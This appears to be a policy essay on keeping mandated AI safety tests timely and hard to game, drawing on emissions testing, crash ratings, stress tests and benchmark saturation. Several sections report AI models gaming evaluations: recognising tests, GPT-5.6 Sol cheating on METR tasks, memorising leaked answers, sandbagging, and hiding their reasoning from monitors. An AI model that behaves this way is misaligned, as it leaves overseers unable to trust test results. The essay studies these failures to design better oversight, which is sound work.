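The amending law instead moved the duties directly to fixed dates: 2 December 2027 for systems covered because of their use, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. The whole process took about eight months, and by the end of it the standards bodies were 15 months late.

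This shows that a legislature can act quickly when a deadline is about to cause trouble for many companies, but not that it could have done the experts' job. Parliament and the member states changed some dates, which is far easier than deciding how to measure the accuracy of hiring software. The change also leaves people affected by these systems without most of the law's protections for 16 more months.

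The case also shows that the response to a late standard affects experts' incentive to finish. The Commission could have written its own common specifications, which would have put pressure on the standards bodies. Postponing the duties removes that pressure. Companies that would rather not have the duties also send experts to the committees, and they have now seen that a late standard can delay those duties. The fixed dates are better in this respect than the Commission's first plan, under which slow committee work would have automatically postponed the duties, up to the final dates.

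### How fast would a panel on AI tests have to be?

One common measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks that models can complete, counted as the time a skilled person would need. Britain's AISI estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that this length doubles about every four months. If the doubling time is *d* months, the length grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over *t* months. With *d* = 4, it grows by a factor of 8 in one year and about 33,000 in five.

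| Time between reviews | Growth if tasks double every four months | Growth if they double every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months (influenza) | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months (anti-doping) | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 28 months (the colorectal update) | 128 times | 16 times |
| 60 months (air quality, by law) | About 33,000 times | About 380 times |

The five-year figures are not forecasts, because they assume that progress continues at exactly the same rate and that task length remains a meaningful measure at that scale. Small differences in the rate compound, so using AISI's more precise doubling time of 4.2 months reduces 33,000 to about 20,000. A model that can now do a one-hour task would be doing tasks of 33,000 hours, or about 16 years of full-time work, and it is hard to say what a single task of that length would be.

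The measure is also based largely on software and cybersecurity tasks, and a model need not succeed at them every time. It provides little information about laboratory biology. Tests don't lose their usefulness in proportion to the growth in task length. Some become useless after one doubling because models already score close to the maximum, while a well-designed trial with human participants might remain informative after several.

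The yearly figure depends much less on the trend continuing, and it is worrying enough. A panel that works like WADA would set a test in September that stayed in force until the end of the following year. By then, on AISI's trend, models would complete tasks about 13 times as long as when the panel set the test.

American rulemaking would add to the delay. Mark and Scher (2025) find in *Governing AI R&D* that White House review can take up to 90 days before an agency proposes a significant rule and another 90 days before the rule is final. Public comment takes 30 to 60 days in between, and up to 180 for complex rules. If both reviews take the full 90 days, these steps take seven to twelve months, not counting time to gather evidence or write the rule. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress should exempt an AI agency from White House review, because otherwise the newest model will be released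 before the rule is issued.

These formal steps took up only a small part of OSHA's 93 months, however. OSHA spent most of the time collecting evidence, waiting for political attention and preparing for lawsuits. Exempting a panel from review and comment would help, but the panel could still be very slow.

### What separates fast bodies from slow ones

The fast bodies collect evidence before they need it. The influenza laboratories work all year, and WADA monitors suspicious drugs before deciding whether to ban them. By contrast, OSHA tends to start much of its research when it starts a rule. This suggests that an AI safety panel would need a permanent supply of test results, including developers' unpublished results, and staff to rerun old tests on each new model. A group of professors who met twice a year and relied on published papers would always be behind the latest models.

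They also answer narrow questions. The influenza experts choose strains, and WADA's advisers mostly decide whether particular substances meet fixed criteria. OSHA, by contrast, has to consider the health risk, the technology and the economics of every affected industry. In the invented virology law, a panel could probably decide within weeks which questions should replace the ones that every model now answers. How much added danger is acceptable is a broader question, and putting both on the same timetable would slow down the first.

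A fixed calendar is useful but not sufficient, because the EPA has one and misses its deadlines. The difference seems to be what happens when a body misses a deadline. If the WHO's experts failed to choose strains in February, vaccine companies worldwide would notice within hours. When the EPA is late, the old limit stays in force and the only immediate consequence is the risk of a lawsuit, which can take years.

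That makes what happens if nobody acts at least as important as the date. In most of these systems, the old rule stays in force. This is harmless if the old rule still works, but not if it requires a saturated AI test. A law could make a required test expire after a year unless the panel renews it, and require developers to justify their own method to the regulator until there is a new test. Developers would then have a reason to help the panel finish on time. Without that requirement, they would have a reason to delay the panel, since they would have no test to pass once the old one expired.

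The remaining difference is how much proof or agreement each change requires. European standards need consensus, and OSHA needs evidence for each chemical that is strong enough to hold up in a hostile court. WADA needs neither, and its list is still binding, so a body can issue binding rules quickly. The drawback is that athletes can lose their careers over a substance whose ban they can't contest.

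AI developers are unlikely to accept the same terms, and courts might not allow them. It may be easier to argue in full only once, about the method the panel uses to replace tests, and then require much less proof for each replacement that follows that method. Updating the 300 virology questions would then be like choosing a strain, while changing the pass mark would still require something closer to OSHA's procedure. OSHA's attempt at a shortcut failed because its statute did not provide a second procedure that required less proof.

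## How do regulators stop a required test from being gamed?

Even a panel that updates its tests on time can get meaningless results, because firms adapt to the tests they take. Gaming a test means improving the result without improving what the test should measure. The best-documented case is European car emissions, where regulators faced both legal loopholes and fraud. They later replaced two tests in different ways, which gives some idea of which remedies work.

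### The laboratory and the road

Until 2017, the EU measured the fuel use and emissions of new cars with the New European Driving Cycle, last amended in the 1990s. Each car ran on rollers in a laboratory, under controlled conditions that made results repeatable and comparable. In 2009 the EU set limits on the average carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of new cars, with penalties for manufacturers that exceeded them, and used this test to check compliance.

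Official CO2 figures had fallen by about 1% a year before the limits and fell by about 3% a year afterwards, and carmakers met the 2015 target two years early. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) compared the official figures with records from about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. Cars emitted about 8% more CO2 on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, and 39% more by 2017. Official emissions fell by 30% over those years, while real emissions probably fell by only about 10%.

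The gap tended to jump when a manufacturer redesigned a model, which suggests that engineers were designing cars around the test. Changes in how people drive don't explain the gap's growth. One study cited by Tietge and colleagues attributes more than half of the gap to tolerances and flexibilities in the laboratory procedure. Another attributes more than a third to the air and rolling resistance figures used to set the laboratory's rollers. Manufacturers supplied these figures, and independent testers measured higher resistance. Air conditioning, which stays off during the test, accounts for a smaller part.

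The gap cost a typical buyer about €400 a year in unexpected fuel. It also put honest manufacturers at a disadvantage, because a rival with less realistic figures could meet the CO2 target more cheaply. A firm that would rather not game a test may therefore feel it has to.

After 2015 the gap stopped growing, although the test had not changed. Carmakers had already met their target, and they may have used up the loopholes or become nervous about public scrutiny.

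### The Volkswagen software

The road results were much worse for nitrogen oxides, which damage health. In 2011 the European Commission's research centre fitted diesel cars with portable instruments and found average emissions two to four times the legal limits, according to a parliamentary resolution published by Greens/EFA, a group in the European Parliament. In parts of some trips, emissions reached 14 times the limit.

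An inquiry by the Parliament later concluded that the Commission and national governments had known about the discrepancy for more than a decade. According to L24's *Car emissions MEPs urge EU Commission and member states to clean up*, national authorities had kept running the standard test, and none had looked for devices that cheat it.

Outsiders uncovered Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), measured emissions from Volkswagen diesels on the road. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* describes how their results led American regulators to investigate. In September 2015, the EPA accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised an emissions test and turned the full emission controls on only during the test. In normal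 driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

About 590,000 cars in the United States had such software, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil cases, on top of earlier settlements worth billions.

Other carmakers besides Volkswagen probably used prohibited devices too. ICCT's *Reassessing NOx emissions from diesel cars* (2023) examined about 1,400 official tests of European diesels approved before the rules required testing on the road. In about 42% of them, emissions were so extreme that the ICCT considers a prohibited device almost certain. The ICCT inferred this from the emissions and did not find the software in each car.

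### How a committee set the tolerance

The European remedy was to measure nitrogen oxides on ordinary roads with portable instruments, a test the Commission had begun preparing before the scandal. A paper in the German parliament's files shows that the Commission planned to adopt the rules in four packages, starting with the procedure and then the numerical limits.

The limits came to a vote on 28 October 2015, less than six weeks after the EPA's accusation. Traffic, weather and driving style affect results on the road, and portable instruments have a margin of error. The rules therefore needed a conformity factor, the multiple of the laboratory limit that a car may emit on the road. The newest diesels have a laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre, so a factor of 1.5 allows them to emit 120 on the road.

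The committee consisted of officials from national governments. The European Commission's *Final minutes of the 51st meeting* (2015) record what they asked for:

| Position | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1.4 | 1.18 |
| Commission's proposal | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Spain | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Sweden | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Italy (would accept) | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Romania | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Bulgaria | 3 | Not stated |
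| Adopted | 2.1 | 1.5 |

The Commission based its final margin of 0.2 on measurement uncertainty. Several governments gave other reasons for wanting a larger margin. Slovenia mentioned industry's ability to adjust, and Romania argued that a stricter factor would make little difference to pollution. In *Real Driving Emissions (RDE)* (2015), the carmakers' association ACEA supported adopting the test quickly but raised many objections to the Commission's version.

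The chairman offered a compromise factor of 2.1, followed by 1.5, which most governments considered too strict. The Commission then described the second step as a factor of 1.0 plus a "measurement tolerance" of 0.5, to be reviewed every year. This allowed the same emissions as a factor of 1.5. The Commission also offered confidentiality for what manufacturers disclose about their emission controls, an extra year for larger vans, and a provision for adjusting road results by formula, and the committee accepted.

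The European Commission (2015) defended the deal as a significant reduction from average emissions of five times the limit (a 400% excess). That was true, but new diesel models could still legally emit more than twice the laboratory limit until 2020. The seemingly technical question of instrument accuracy had become a negotiation over how much time to give the industry.

Paris, Brussels and Madrid persuaded an EU court to annul part of the regulation at the end of 2018. A year later, national governments agreed on a conformity factor of 1.43 and, according to Agence Europe's *Dieselgate, Member States want to maintain control of conformity factor*, insisted that the decision remain political. In 2022 a higher court overturned the 2018 ruling because the cities had no right to bring the case.

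### What happened on the road afterwards

Despite the generous tolerances, the road test worked. In *Detected or not?*, Yang, Rushton and Tate analysed 359,502 roadside measurements taken in Switzerland, Italy, Poland and the Czech Republic between 2021 and 2023. Instruments beside or above the road measured the exhaust of each passing car. Diesels that were approved under the road test and in good working order emitted so little nitrogen oxide that the instruments often couldn't distinguish it from zero.

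These measurements are strong evidence because the cars were in ordinary traffic, not an official test. If manufacturers had merely learned to recognise the road test, roadside instruments should have caught them. TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025) calls the change overdue and very successful.

For CO2, the EU kept the official test in the laboratory, but in 2017 it began replacing the old driving cycle with a more realistic one, and from 2021 it required new cars to carry fuel meters. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) used data from these meters in about 8 million cars. It found that cars with combustion engines, including ordinary hybrids, emitted 18% more than the official figure if registered in 2021 and 19% more if registered in 2023. Plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted about five times the official figure,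 mainly because that figure is based on much more electric driving than people actually do.

The better laboratory test therefore narrowed the gap but didn't close it, and it has started to grow again. The two pollutants are not perfectly comparable, because exhaust equipment can remove nitrogen oxides, but a car must burn less fuel to emit less CO2. Even so, testing cars in realistic use seems to have been more effective than improving the laboratory test.

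### Crash ratings and the untested side

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit, rates cars by crashing them. No law requires its tests, but good ratings help sell cars. In 2012 it added a test in which the driver's-side quarter of the car's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. Such crashes made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of cars rated good in its older test.

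Manufacturers often strengthened only the driver's side of their cars. *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* (Mueller and Nolan, 2016) reported passenger-side crash tests of seven small sport-utility vehicles that all had top ratings for the driver's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson protected both sides equally well, according to Gardner Web's *IIHS May Add "Small Overlap" Crash Test for Passenger Side*. The Toyota RAV4 would have received the worst rating, "poor". Inspecting the cars was not enough to find the problem, because some that looked symmetrical still performed differently on each side.

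When the IIHS published its first passenger-side ratings in 2017, no car's structure was rated poor or marginal. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) suggests that the previous year's research had warned manufacturers that a new test was coming.

Unlike the laboratory tricks with CO2, improving only the driver's side produced a real benefit. Drivers of cars rated "good" in the driver-side test are 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated "poor", according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits*. The institute had encouraged manufacturers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more models quickly. It would have been a mistake to treat a driver-side rating as evidence of how well the car protects the passenger, and then to leave the passenger side untested for too long.

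An AI developer could do something similar by training a model to refuse dangerous requests only in the form a test uses. That might stop some careless misuse, but the test result would overstate the protection.

### Should banks see the Federal Reserve's models?

Each year the US Federal Reserve estimates how well large banks would withstand a hypothetical recession. The result affects how much capital they must hold to absorb losses. For years the Fed kept important details of its models secret. A bank that knows exactly how the Fed calculates losses can improve its result without reducing its real risk by moving into assets whose risks the models underestimate.

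Banks objected that they couldn't plan for or check a requirement calculated with hidden models. Hintze (2026) reports that a 2024 lawsuit blamed the opaque models for volatile outcomes. In October 2025, according to a summary by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025), the Fed proposed to publish the models and invite public comment on them, on later material changes to them and on each year's scenarios. It also asked for comments on the 2026 scenarios.

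FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* quotes Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, who welcomed the change but was disappointed that the Fed had acted only once a lawsuit was inevitable. On 4 February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) adopted scenarios very similar to the ones it had proposed. It also froze the existing capital requirements linked to the tests until 2027, when it can calculate new ones with models that take the comments into account.

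Publishing the models could make them more accurate, because outsiders can find errors in them. It could also encourage banks to make the same investments, so that a flaw in the Fed's formula would affect many banks at once. It is too early to tell which effect will be larger.

An AI panel could publish what a test measures, how it scores answers and the reasons for the pass mark, while keeping the questions secret. This split is harder to make in banking. Published questions can become useless as soon as models train on them, whereas a loss formula may remain somewhat useful after publication.

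### How AI tests can be gamed

Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the internet. If a test's questions and answers are in that text, a model may repeat answers it couldn't have worked out. This can happen by accident, because developers don't know everything in their training data.

Training a model on a test's answers raises its score, which helps the developer when a high score means good behaviour. But in a test of dangerous knowledge, such as the 300 virology questions in the invented law, the developer wants a low score. It could train the model to fail or refuse those questions while leaving most of its knowledge of virology intact.

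A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is taking a test. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that signs of test awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental run, a result that does not apply to models in general. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model changes its behaviour, but it makes good behaviour in the test less convincing.

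The comparison with Volkswagen is only partly right, because Volkswagen installed software to recognise the test. A model could learn during training to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and a ban on deliberate cheating would not cover that.

Models can also break the rules of a test while trying to do well. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a fault in the test environment or used a forbidden strategy. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimate depended mostly on how METR treated those attempts:

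| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these measurements robust. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR concluded that the model was probably not far beyond its competitors, based on the general trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

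Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's usual scoring rule, which counts cheating as failure, but would need the safeguards under either of the other two rules. In a test of dangerous ability, counting cheating as failure can make a model that cheats look weaker and therefore safer. The rule is better suited to exams, where candidates want a high score. An evidence standard would have to specify in advance how testers score cheating. It should probably require them to report all three figures, and to repair the faults and run the test again if the figures fall on different sides of the threshold.

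### What the countermeasures cost

A **held-out test** keeps its questions secret from those who take it. This prevents a developer from preparing for particular questions and keeps them out of training data. But outsiders can't check secret questions for mistakes, and the secrecy ends quickly if testers send the questions to a model on the developer's computers, where the developer can record them. Secrecy also doesn't stop a model from recognising the style of a test.

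A panel could draw a new random set of questions for each test from a large store. If the store has *N* questions and each test uses *n*, a developer that records every question will have seen, on average, a share of 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*k* after *k* tests. With 3,000 questions and 300 per test, that is 10% after one test, 41% after five and 65% after ten. The panel would therefore have to keep replacing questions, which is expensive when each one takes an expert hours to write.

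New questions may be harder or easier than old ones, which makes results difficult to compare. Testers can reuse some secret questions in every round to make comparison possible, though these are the most likely to leak. Comparing scores on old and new questions of similar difficulty is also a good way to detect gaming. A large difference would suggest gaming, much like a gap between a car's test results in the laboratory and on the road.

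Regulators can also rotate the conditions of a test. If the IIHS had chosen at random which side of each car to test from the start, manufacturers would have had a strong reason to strengthen both sides. They might also have taken longer to protect drivers, who are in every car that crashes.

**Unannounced tests.** An inspector could use a released model through an ordinary account, without telling the developer. This checks the version the public uses, with its normal settings, and the developer can't prepare a special one. The inspector would need legal permission, since many such tests would break the product's terms of use. An unannounced test measures the model and its filters together, so it can't show what the model could do without the filters. It also can't take place before release, when a regulator most wants the result.

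Monitoring models in use is the closest equivalent to the roadside instruments and fuel meters. A developer could record attempts at dangerous use and serious misbehaviour by its models, and a regulator could compare those records with the test results. METR considers it reassuring that OpenAI's extensive internal monitoring uncovered incidents with GPT-5.6 Sol and that OpenAI shared information about them. METR would worry more if a later model appeared much better behaved, because that model might only have learned to avoid detection. METR says a traditional test before release can't determine whether this has happened, and outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out.

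Monitoring raises privacy problems, and the developer can't monitor copies that people run on their own computers. It is also much less informative about rare disasters. A diesel vehicle emits nitrogen oxides on every trip, so a few hundred thousand measurements give a clear result, whereas an attempt to make a biological weapon might happen once in many millions of conversations, if at all.

**Penalties for tuning to the test.** Volkswagen faced large penalties for its emissions-cheating software, but they depended on a clear prohibition and on someone finding the software. Most of the gap between cars' CO2 emissions in tests and on the road came from carmakers using loopholes, which broke no obvious rule. An AI law could forbid developers from training on known test items or submitting a version that differs from the one they sell. It could also require them to state confidentially how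 they prepared a model for testing, much as European carmakers have to disclose their emission-control strategies to the authorities.

Fining developers for every sign of cheating would be counterproductive because it would give them a reason to train the signs away. METR praises OpenAI for not penalizing the model's written reasoning during training, since this could teach the model to hide its intentions. It would be safer to punish developers for concealment and for deliberately tuning a model to the test, and to require more testing when a model cheats on its own.

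Europe may adopt a remedy that doesn't require proof of intent. The Commission must assess a mechanism that would adjust each manufacturer's CO2 performance if the gap between official and real emissions grows. Díaz and colleagues want the mechanism to lower the manufacturer's later targets to offset the excess. For AI, a panel could demand a wider safety margin from a developer whose models do much worse in unannounced tests than in official ones. The developer would then gain little from an unrealistic result, whether or not it had cheated.

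### Who keeps the questions, and who hears complaints?

The developer can't hold the secret test questions, and a panel of part-time experts is not a good choice either. Its members may have colleagues or future employers in the industry, and they have no secure computers for running a model. A government testing body, such as the UK's AISI or the EU's AI Office, would be more suitable. The panel would decide what the test should measure, and the testing body would write, store and use the questions.

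Ideally the testing body would run a copy of the model on its own computers. Developers will worry about theft, so they may insist on keeping it on theirs. In that case the testing body should assume that the developer has seen every question it sends, and use the important ones only once.

A testing body could hide its mistakes if no one else sees its questions. The panel should inspect a sample of them each year, including questions that nearly every model gets wrong, since the answer key may be wrong. Retired questions that contain no dangerous information could be made public so that outside researchers can judge their quality.

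A developer needs a realistic way to contest a result without seeing the secret questions. It should receive the scoring method, some example questions, its scores by subject and a description of how the testers ran the model. If it objects, an independent referee with access to the secret material could examine the disputed questions and the model's answers. The referee could throw out faulty questions, order a new test with different ones, or uphold the result with reasons. If blocking the model might be very costly, the new test should have a preset deadline of days or weeks. How much of this the law requires as fair notice is a separate question.

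The developer should not control what the testers publish. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review concerned confidentiality and did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR warns against treating such an evaluation as formal oversight. In a required test, a developer could ask to have a trade secret removed from the report, but the result would be published even if the developer disliked it.

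## Who decides that a test is out of date?

A test can stop working even if nobody games it. When AI tests have stopped working, the test's owner or a company whose models take the test has usually noticed and announced it. No public body has had to decide whether one of these tests is out of date, because no law requires any of them by name. A panel in charge of required tests would have to decide this often, and the right response would depend on why the test had stopped working.

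| Problem | How to detect it | What it does to old results | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | The best models all score near the maximum | Weak models' scores still mean something, but strong models look alike | A harder test |
| Errors in the questions | Experts recheck questions that strong models miss | Many past scores are wrong | Correct or remove the questions and rescore |
| Leakage into training data | Models recite answers, or do worse on new questions | Scores after the leak are unreliable | New questions of the same kind |
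| A change in the risk | Research or incidents reveal a danger the test doesn't cover | Scores are correct but answer the wrong question | A different test |

### Two coding tests in five months

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. A model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and automated tests check whether the change works. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after engineers screened 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark.

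By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the problems. Some checks required a particular function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others tested for features it left out.

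The flawed problems make up about 16% of the full 500. A model that solved every problem except these would score about 84%, so 80.9% was probably close to the real maximum.

The answers had also leaked. OpenAI used one model to probe three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's written reasoning used information recalled from the software's release notes.

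OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but retracted that recommendation in July 2026. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. One review, in which AI agents investigated suspicious tasks and a researcher made the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks. A separate review by software engineers found 249. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

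A panel that had followed OpenAI's advice in February would have had to replace the test again within five months. It would have done better to audit the new test before adopting it. AI agents now make such audits easier, though the engineers still found more faults than the agents did.

OpenAI also had a conflict of interest, since its models compete on these tests and Anthropic held the top score on SWE-bench Verified when OpenAI abandoned it. The audit still seems sound, because OpenAI published examples that outsiders can check. But a company could choose not to report a broken test that made its models look good, so a panel shouldn't have to wait for a company to report the problem.

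Both benchmarks measure capability, and a model's skill at fixing software doesn't by itself show whether the model is safe. But OpenAI uses such results in its decisions about safety and deployment. If a law required extra safeguards above a certain score, checks that reject correct answers would lower a model's score and delay the safeguards. Leaked answers would usually raise the score and trigger the safeguards sooner.

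### A mathematics test and a measuring limit

The research organisation Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, nearly all of them secret. OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to some of the problems. When Epoch launched the hardest group, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

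The two scores come from slightly different versions of the test. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven, leaving 43, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The errors can't explain most of the rise from 5% to 97.6%, but they had gone uncorrected for almost a year in a test that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted.

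METR ran into a different problem with its time horizons. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's results, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, its time horizon is near or beyond the end of the data, and a few tasks determine the estimate.

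In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The following month, METR described the new suite as "nearly saturated". Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it is very hard to tell models apart in this range.

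In May METR added a notice to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long. The choice of statistical method also matters more as models solve more of the tasks in a suite. When METR fixed a modelling mistake in March, its estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%, while those for older models changed less.

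METR published a further round of evaluations in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The open-ended tasks partly address a change in the risk. METR's earlier tasks had clear instructions and answers a computer could check, but if the worry is that AI will speed up AI research, a test also needs to cover judgement, such as choosing what to study.

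METR was open about all this, and nobody had to stop using its estimates. If the test had been required, a notice that results above 16 hours are unreliable would have left the regulator unable to tell whether the best models exceeded any limit above 16 hours.

### How other fields retire a test

Chemical regulators share a list of tests. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, publishes guidelines for testing whether chemicals are harmful. Laboratories usually have to show that a new method gives consistent results before national officials approve it by consensus. Under a 1981 decision on mutual acceptance of data, member countries must accept each other's safety data if the laboratory followed these guidelines and the OECD's rules on good laboratory practice. A company can therefore test a chemical once and use the result in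 many countries.

The OECD can revise a guideline or delete it. In December 2002, it deleted the guideline for a test that estimates the dose of a chemical that kills half the animals given it. The OECD had adopted alternatives that use fewer animals in 1992, 1996 and 1998, but laboratories could still choose the old test until the deletion. Results from before the deletion remained acceptable, so companies didn't have to repeat old studies on more animals. A panel for AI tests would similarly need the power to remove a test, as well as to add a better one.

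The OECD is much slower at dealing with a new kind of risk. In the 1990s scientists became concerned about chemicals that interfere with hormones. Many existing tests were not designed to detect these chemicals. The OECD began a programme on the problem in 1998 and adopted a guideline for one of the main screening tests in 2007.

For medical devices, the FDA keeps a public list of recognised standards, most of them written by private bodies. A manufacturer can declare that its device conforms to one of these standards, which reduces the evidence it has to submit. When a new edition comes out, the FDA usually accepts the old one until a set date. In 2019, for example, it recognised a new edition of the main standard on managing device risk, and it accepted the 2007 edition until December 2022.

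Anyone can ask the FDA to recognise a standard, and the FDA must answer within 60 days and give its reasons. It can also withdraw recognition from a standard that is no longer appropriate. This arrangement would suit AI fairly well, because organisations such as METR and Epoch could continue to own and improve their tests while the panel decided which ones counted in law. However, a three-year transition would be longer than the useful life of any of the AI tests above.

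Euro NCAP is a European organisation that rates the safety of new cars, although no law requires its ratings. It announces stricter tests years in advance, and from 2026 it plans to revise them every three years so that manufacturers know when to expect changes and can design for them. The Fiat Punto received five stars in 2005 and none in 2017. The car had changed little, but the tests had become much harder and its competitors much safer. Euro NCAP puts the year on each rating, so buyers can at least see that five stars from 2005 are not equivalent to five stars from 2017.

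Cars take years to develop, so Euro NCAP can guess reasonably well what new cars will be able to do in three years. AI progress is harder to predict, and nobody predicted that the hardest tier of FrontierMath would last 14 months. It therefore makes more sense to retire an AI test when AI systems reach a result chosen in advance than to retire it on a set date.

### An 80% trigger

Suppose the panel must replace a test once the best model scores above 80%. ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples, is not a safety test, but its well-documented history shows how this requirement might work. When ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, launched it in March 2025, the best models scored only a few per cent. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% in February 2026, so the panel would have had to replace the test after 11 months.

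The table shows the share of time during which developers would have had a working test, depending on how often the panel checks it. It assumes that the panel schedules its reviews from the day it adopted the test, and that the test works perfectly until the trigger fires and not at all afterwards.

| Frequency of review | Replacement ready at once | Replacement takes six months to build |
|---|---|---|
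| Continuous | 100% | 65% |
| Yearly | 92% | 61% |
| Every five years | 18% | 17% |

Five-yearly review is useless here. Yearly review looks nearly as good as continuous review, but only because the test happened to last 11 months, just under a year. If it had lasted 13 months, a yearly panel would not have noticed until month 24, and the figure would have been 54% even with a replacement ready.

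Having a replacement ready matters more than moving from yearly to continuous review. An earlier warning, at 50%, would not have helped much, because the best score on ARC-AGI-2 passed 50% in December 2025 and 80% two months later. The panel should therefore start work on the next test on the day it adopts the current one. AI can't yet do most of that work. In METR's November evaluations, models tried to design new tests, but Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the tests useful.

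A trigger based on the top score can also fail to fire. If about 16% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified reject correct answers, a trigger set at 85% might never have fired, or only after a model had memorised enough answers. The original Tier 4 of FrontierMath had the same weakness, with up to 19 faulty problems out of 50. The panel would need to audit a sample of questions first and set the trigger below the highest score a model could honestly get.

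The 80% figure is also less relevant to a legal test than the pass mark. If the virologists' average in the invented law were 40%, the quiz would stop separating new models once they all scored above 40%, long before any of them reached 80%. A better trigger might be that every leading model released in the past six months got the same result. That could mean the test is obsolete, or that the models are all dangerous (or all safe), so it should prompt a review within weeks instead of automatic replacement.

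Developers can also influence a trigger, for example by keeping their highest scores private, so the government testing body should measure the scores itself. Outsiders should be able to report errors and get a reasoned answer by a deadline, as they can when they ask the FDA to recognise a standard.

The panel has to consider incidents and new research to judge whether the risk has changed, because test scores don't measure this. Reviewing once a year is probably often enough, with an extra review after a serious incident. Five years might still be a suitable interval for reviewing the legislature's definition of the risk, but it is too long for the tests. When a trigger is met, the test should lapse unless the panel publishes its reasons for keeping it. The testing body would report the scores, and developers could give evidence but not vote.

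### Moving from the old test to the new one

Scores on two tests are hard to compare even when they use the same unit. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that METR rates tasks by how long they take people because there is no obvious way to compare scores across ordinary benchmarks. But the same model, GPT-5, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original suite and 3 hours 34 minutes in its January table for the new one. A law that required safeguards for models with time horizons above three hours would have covered GPT-5 under the new suite but not under the old one.

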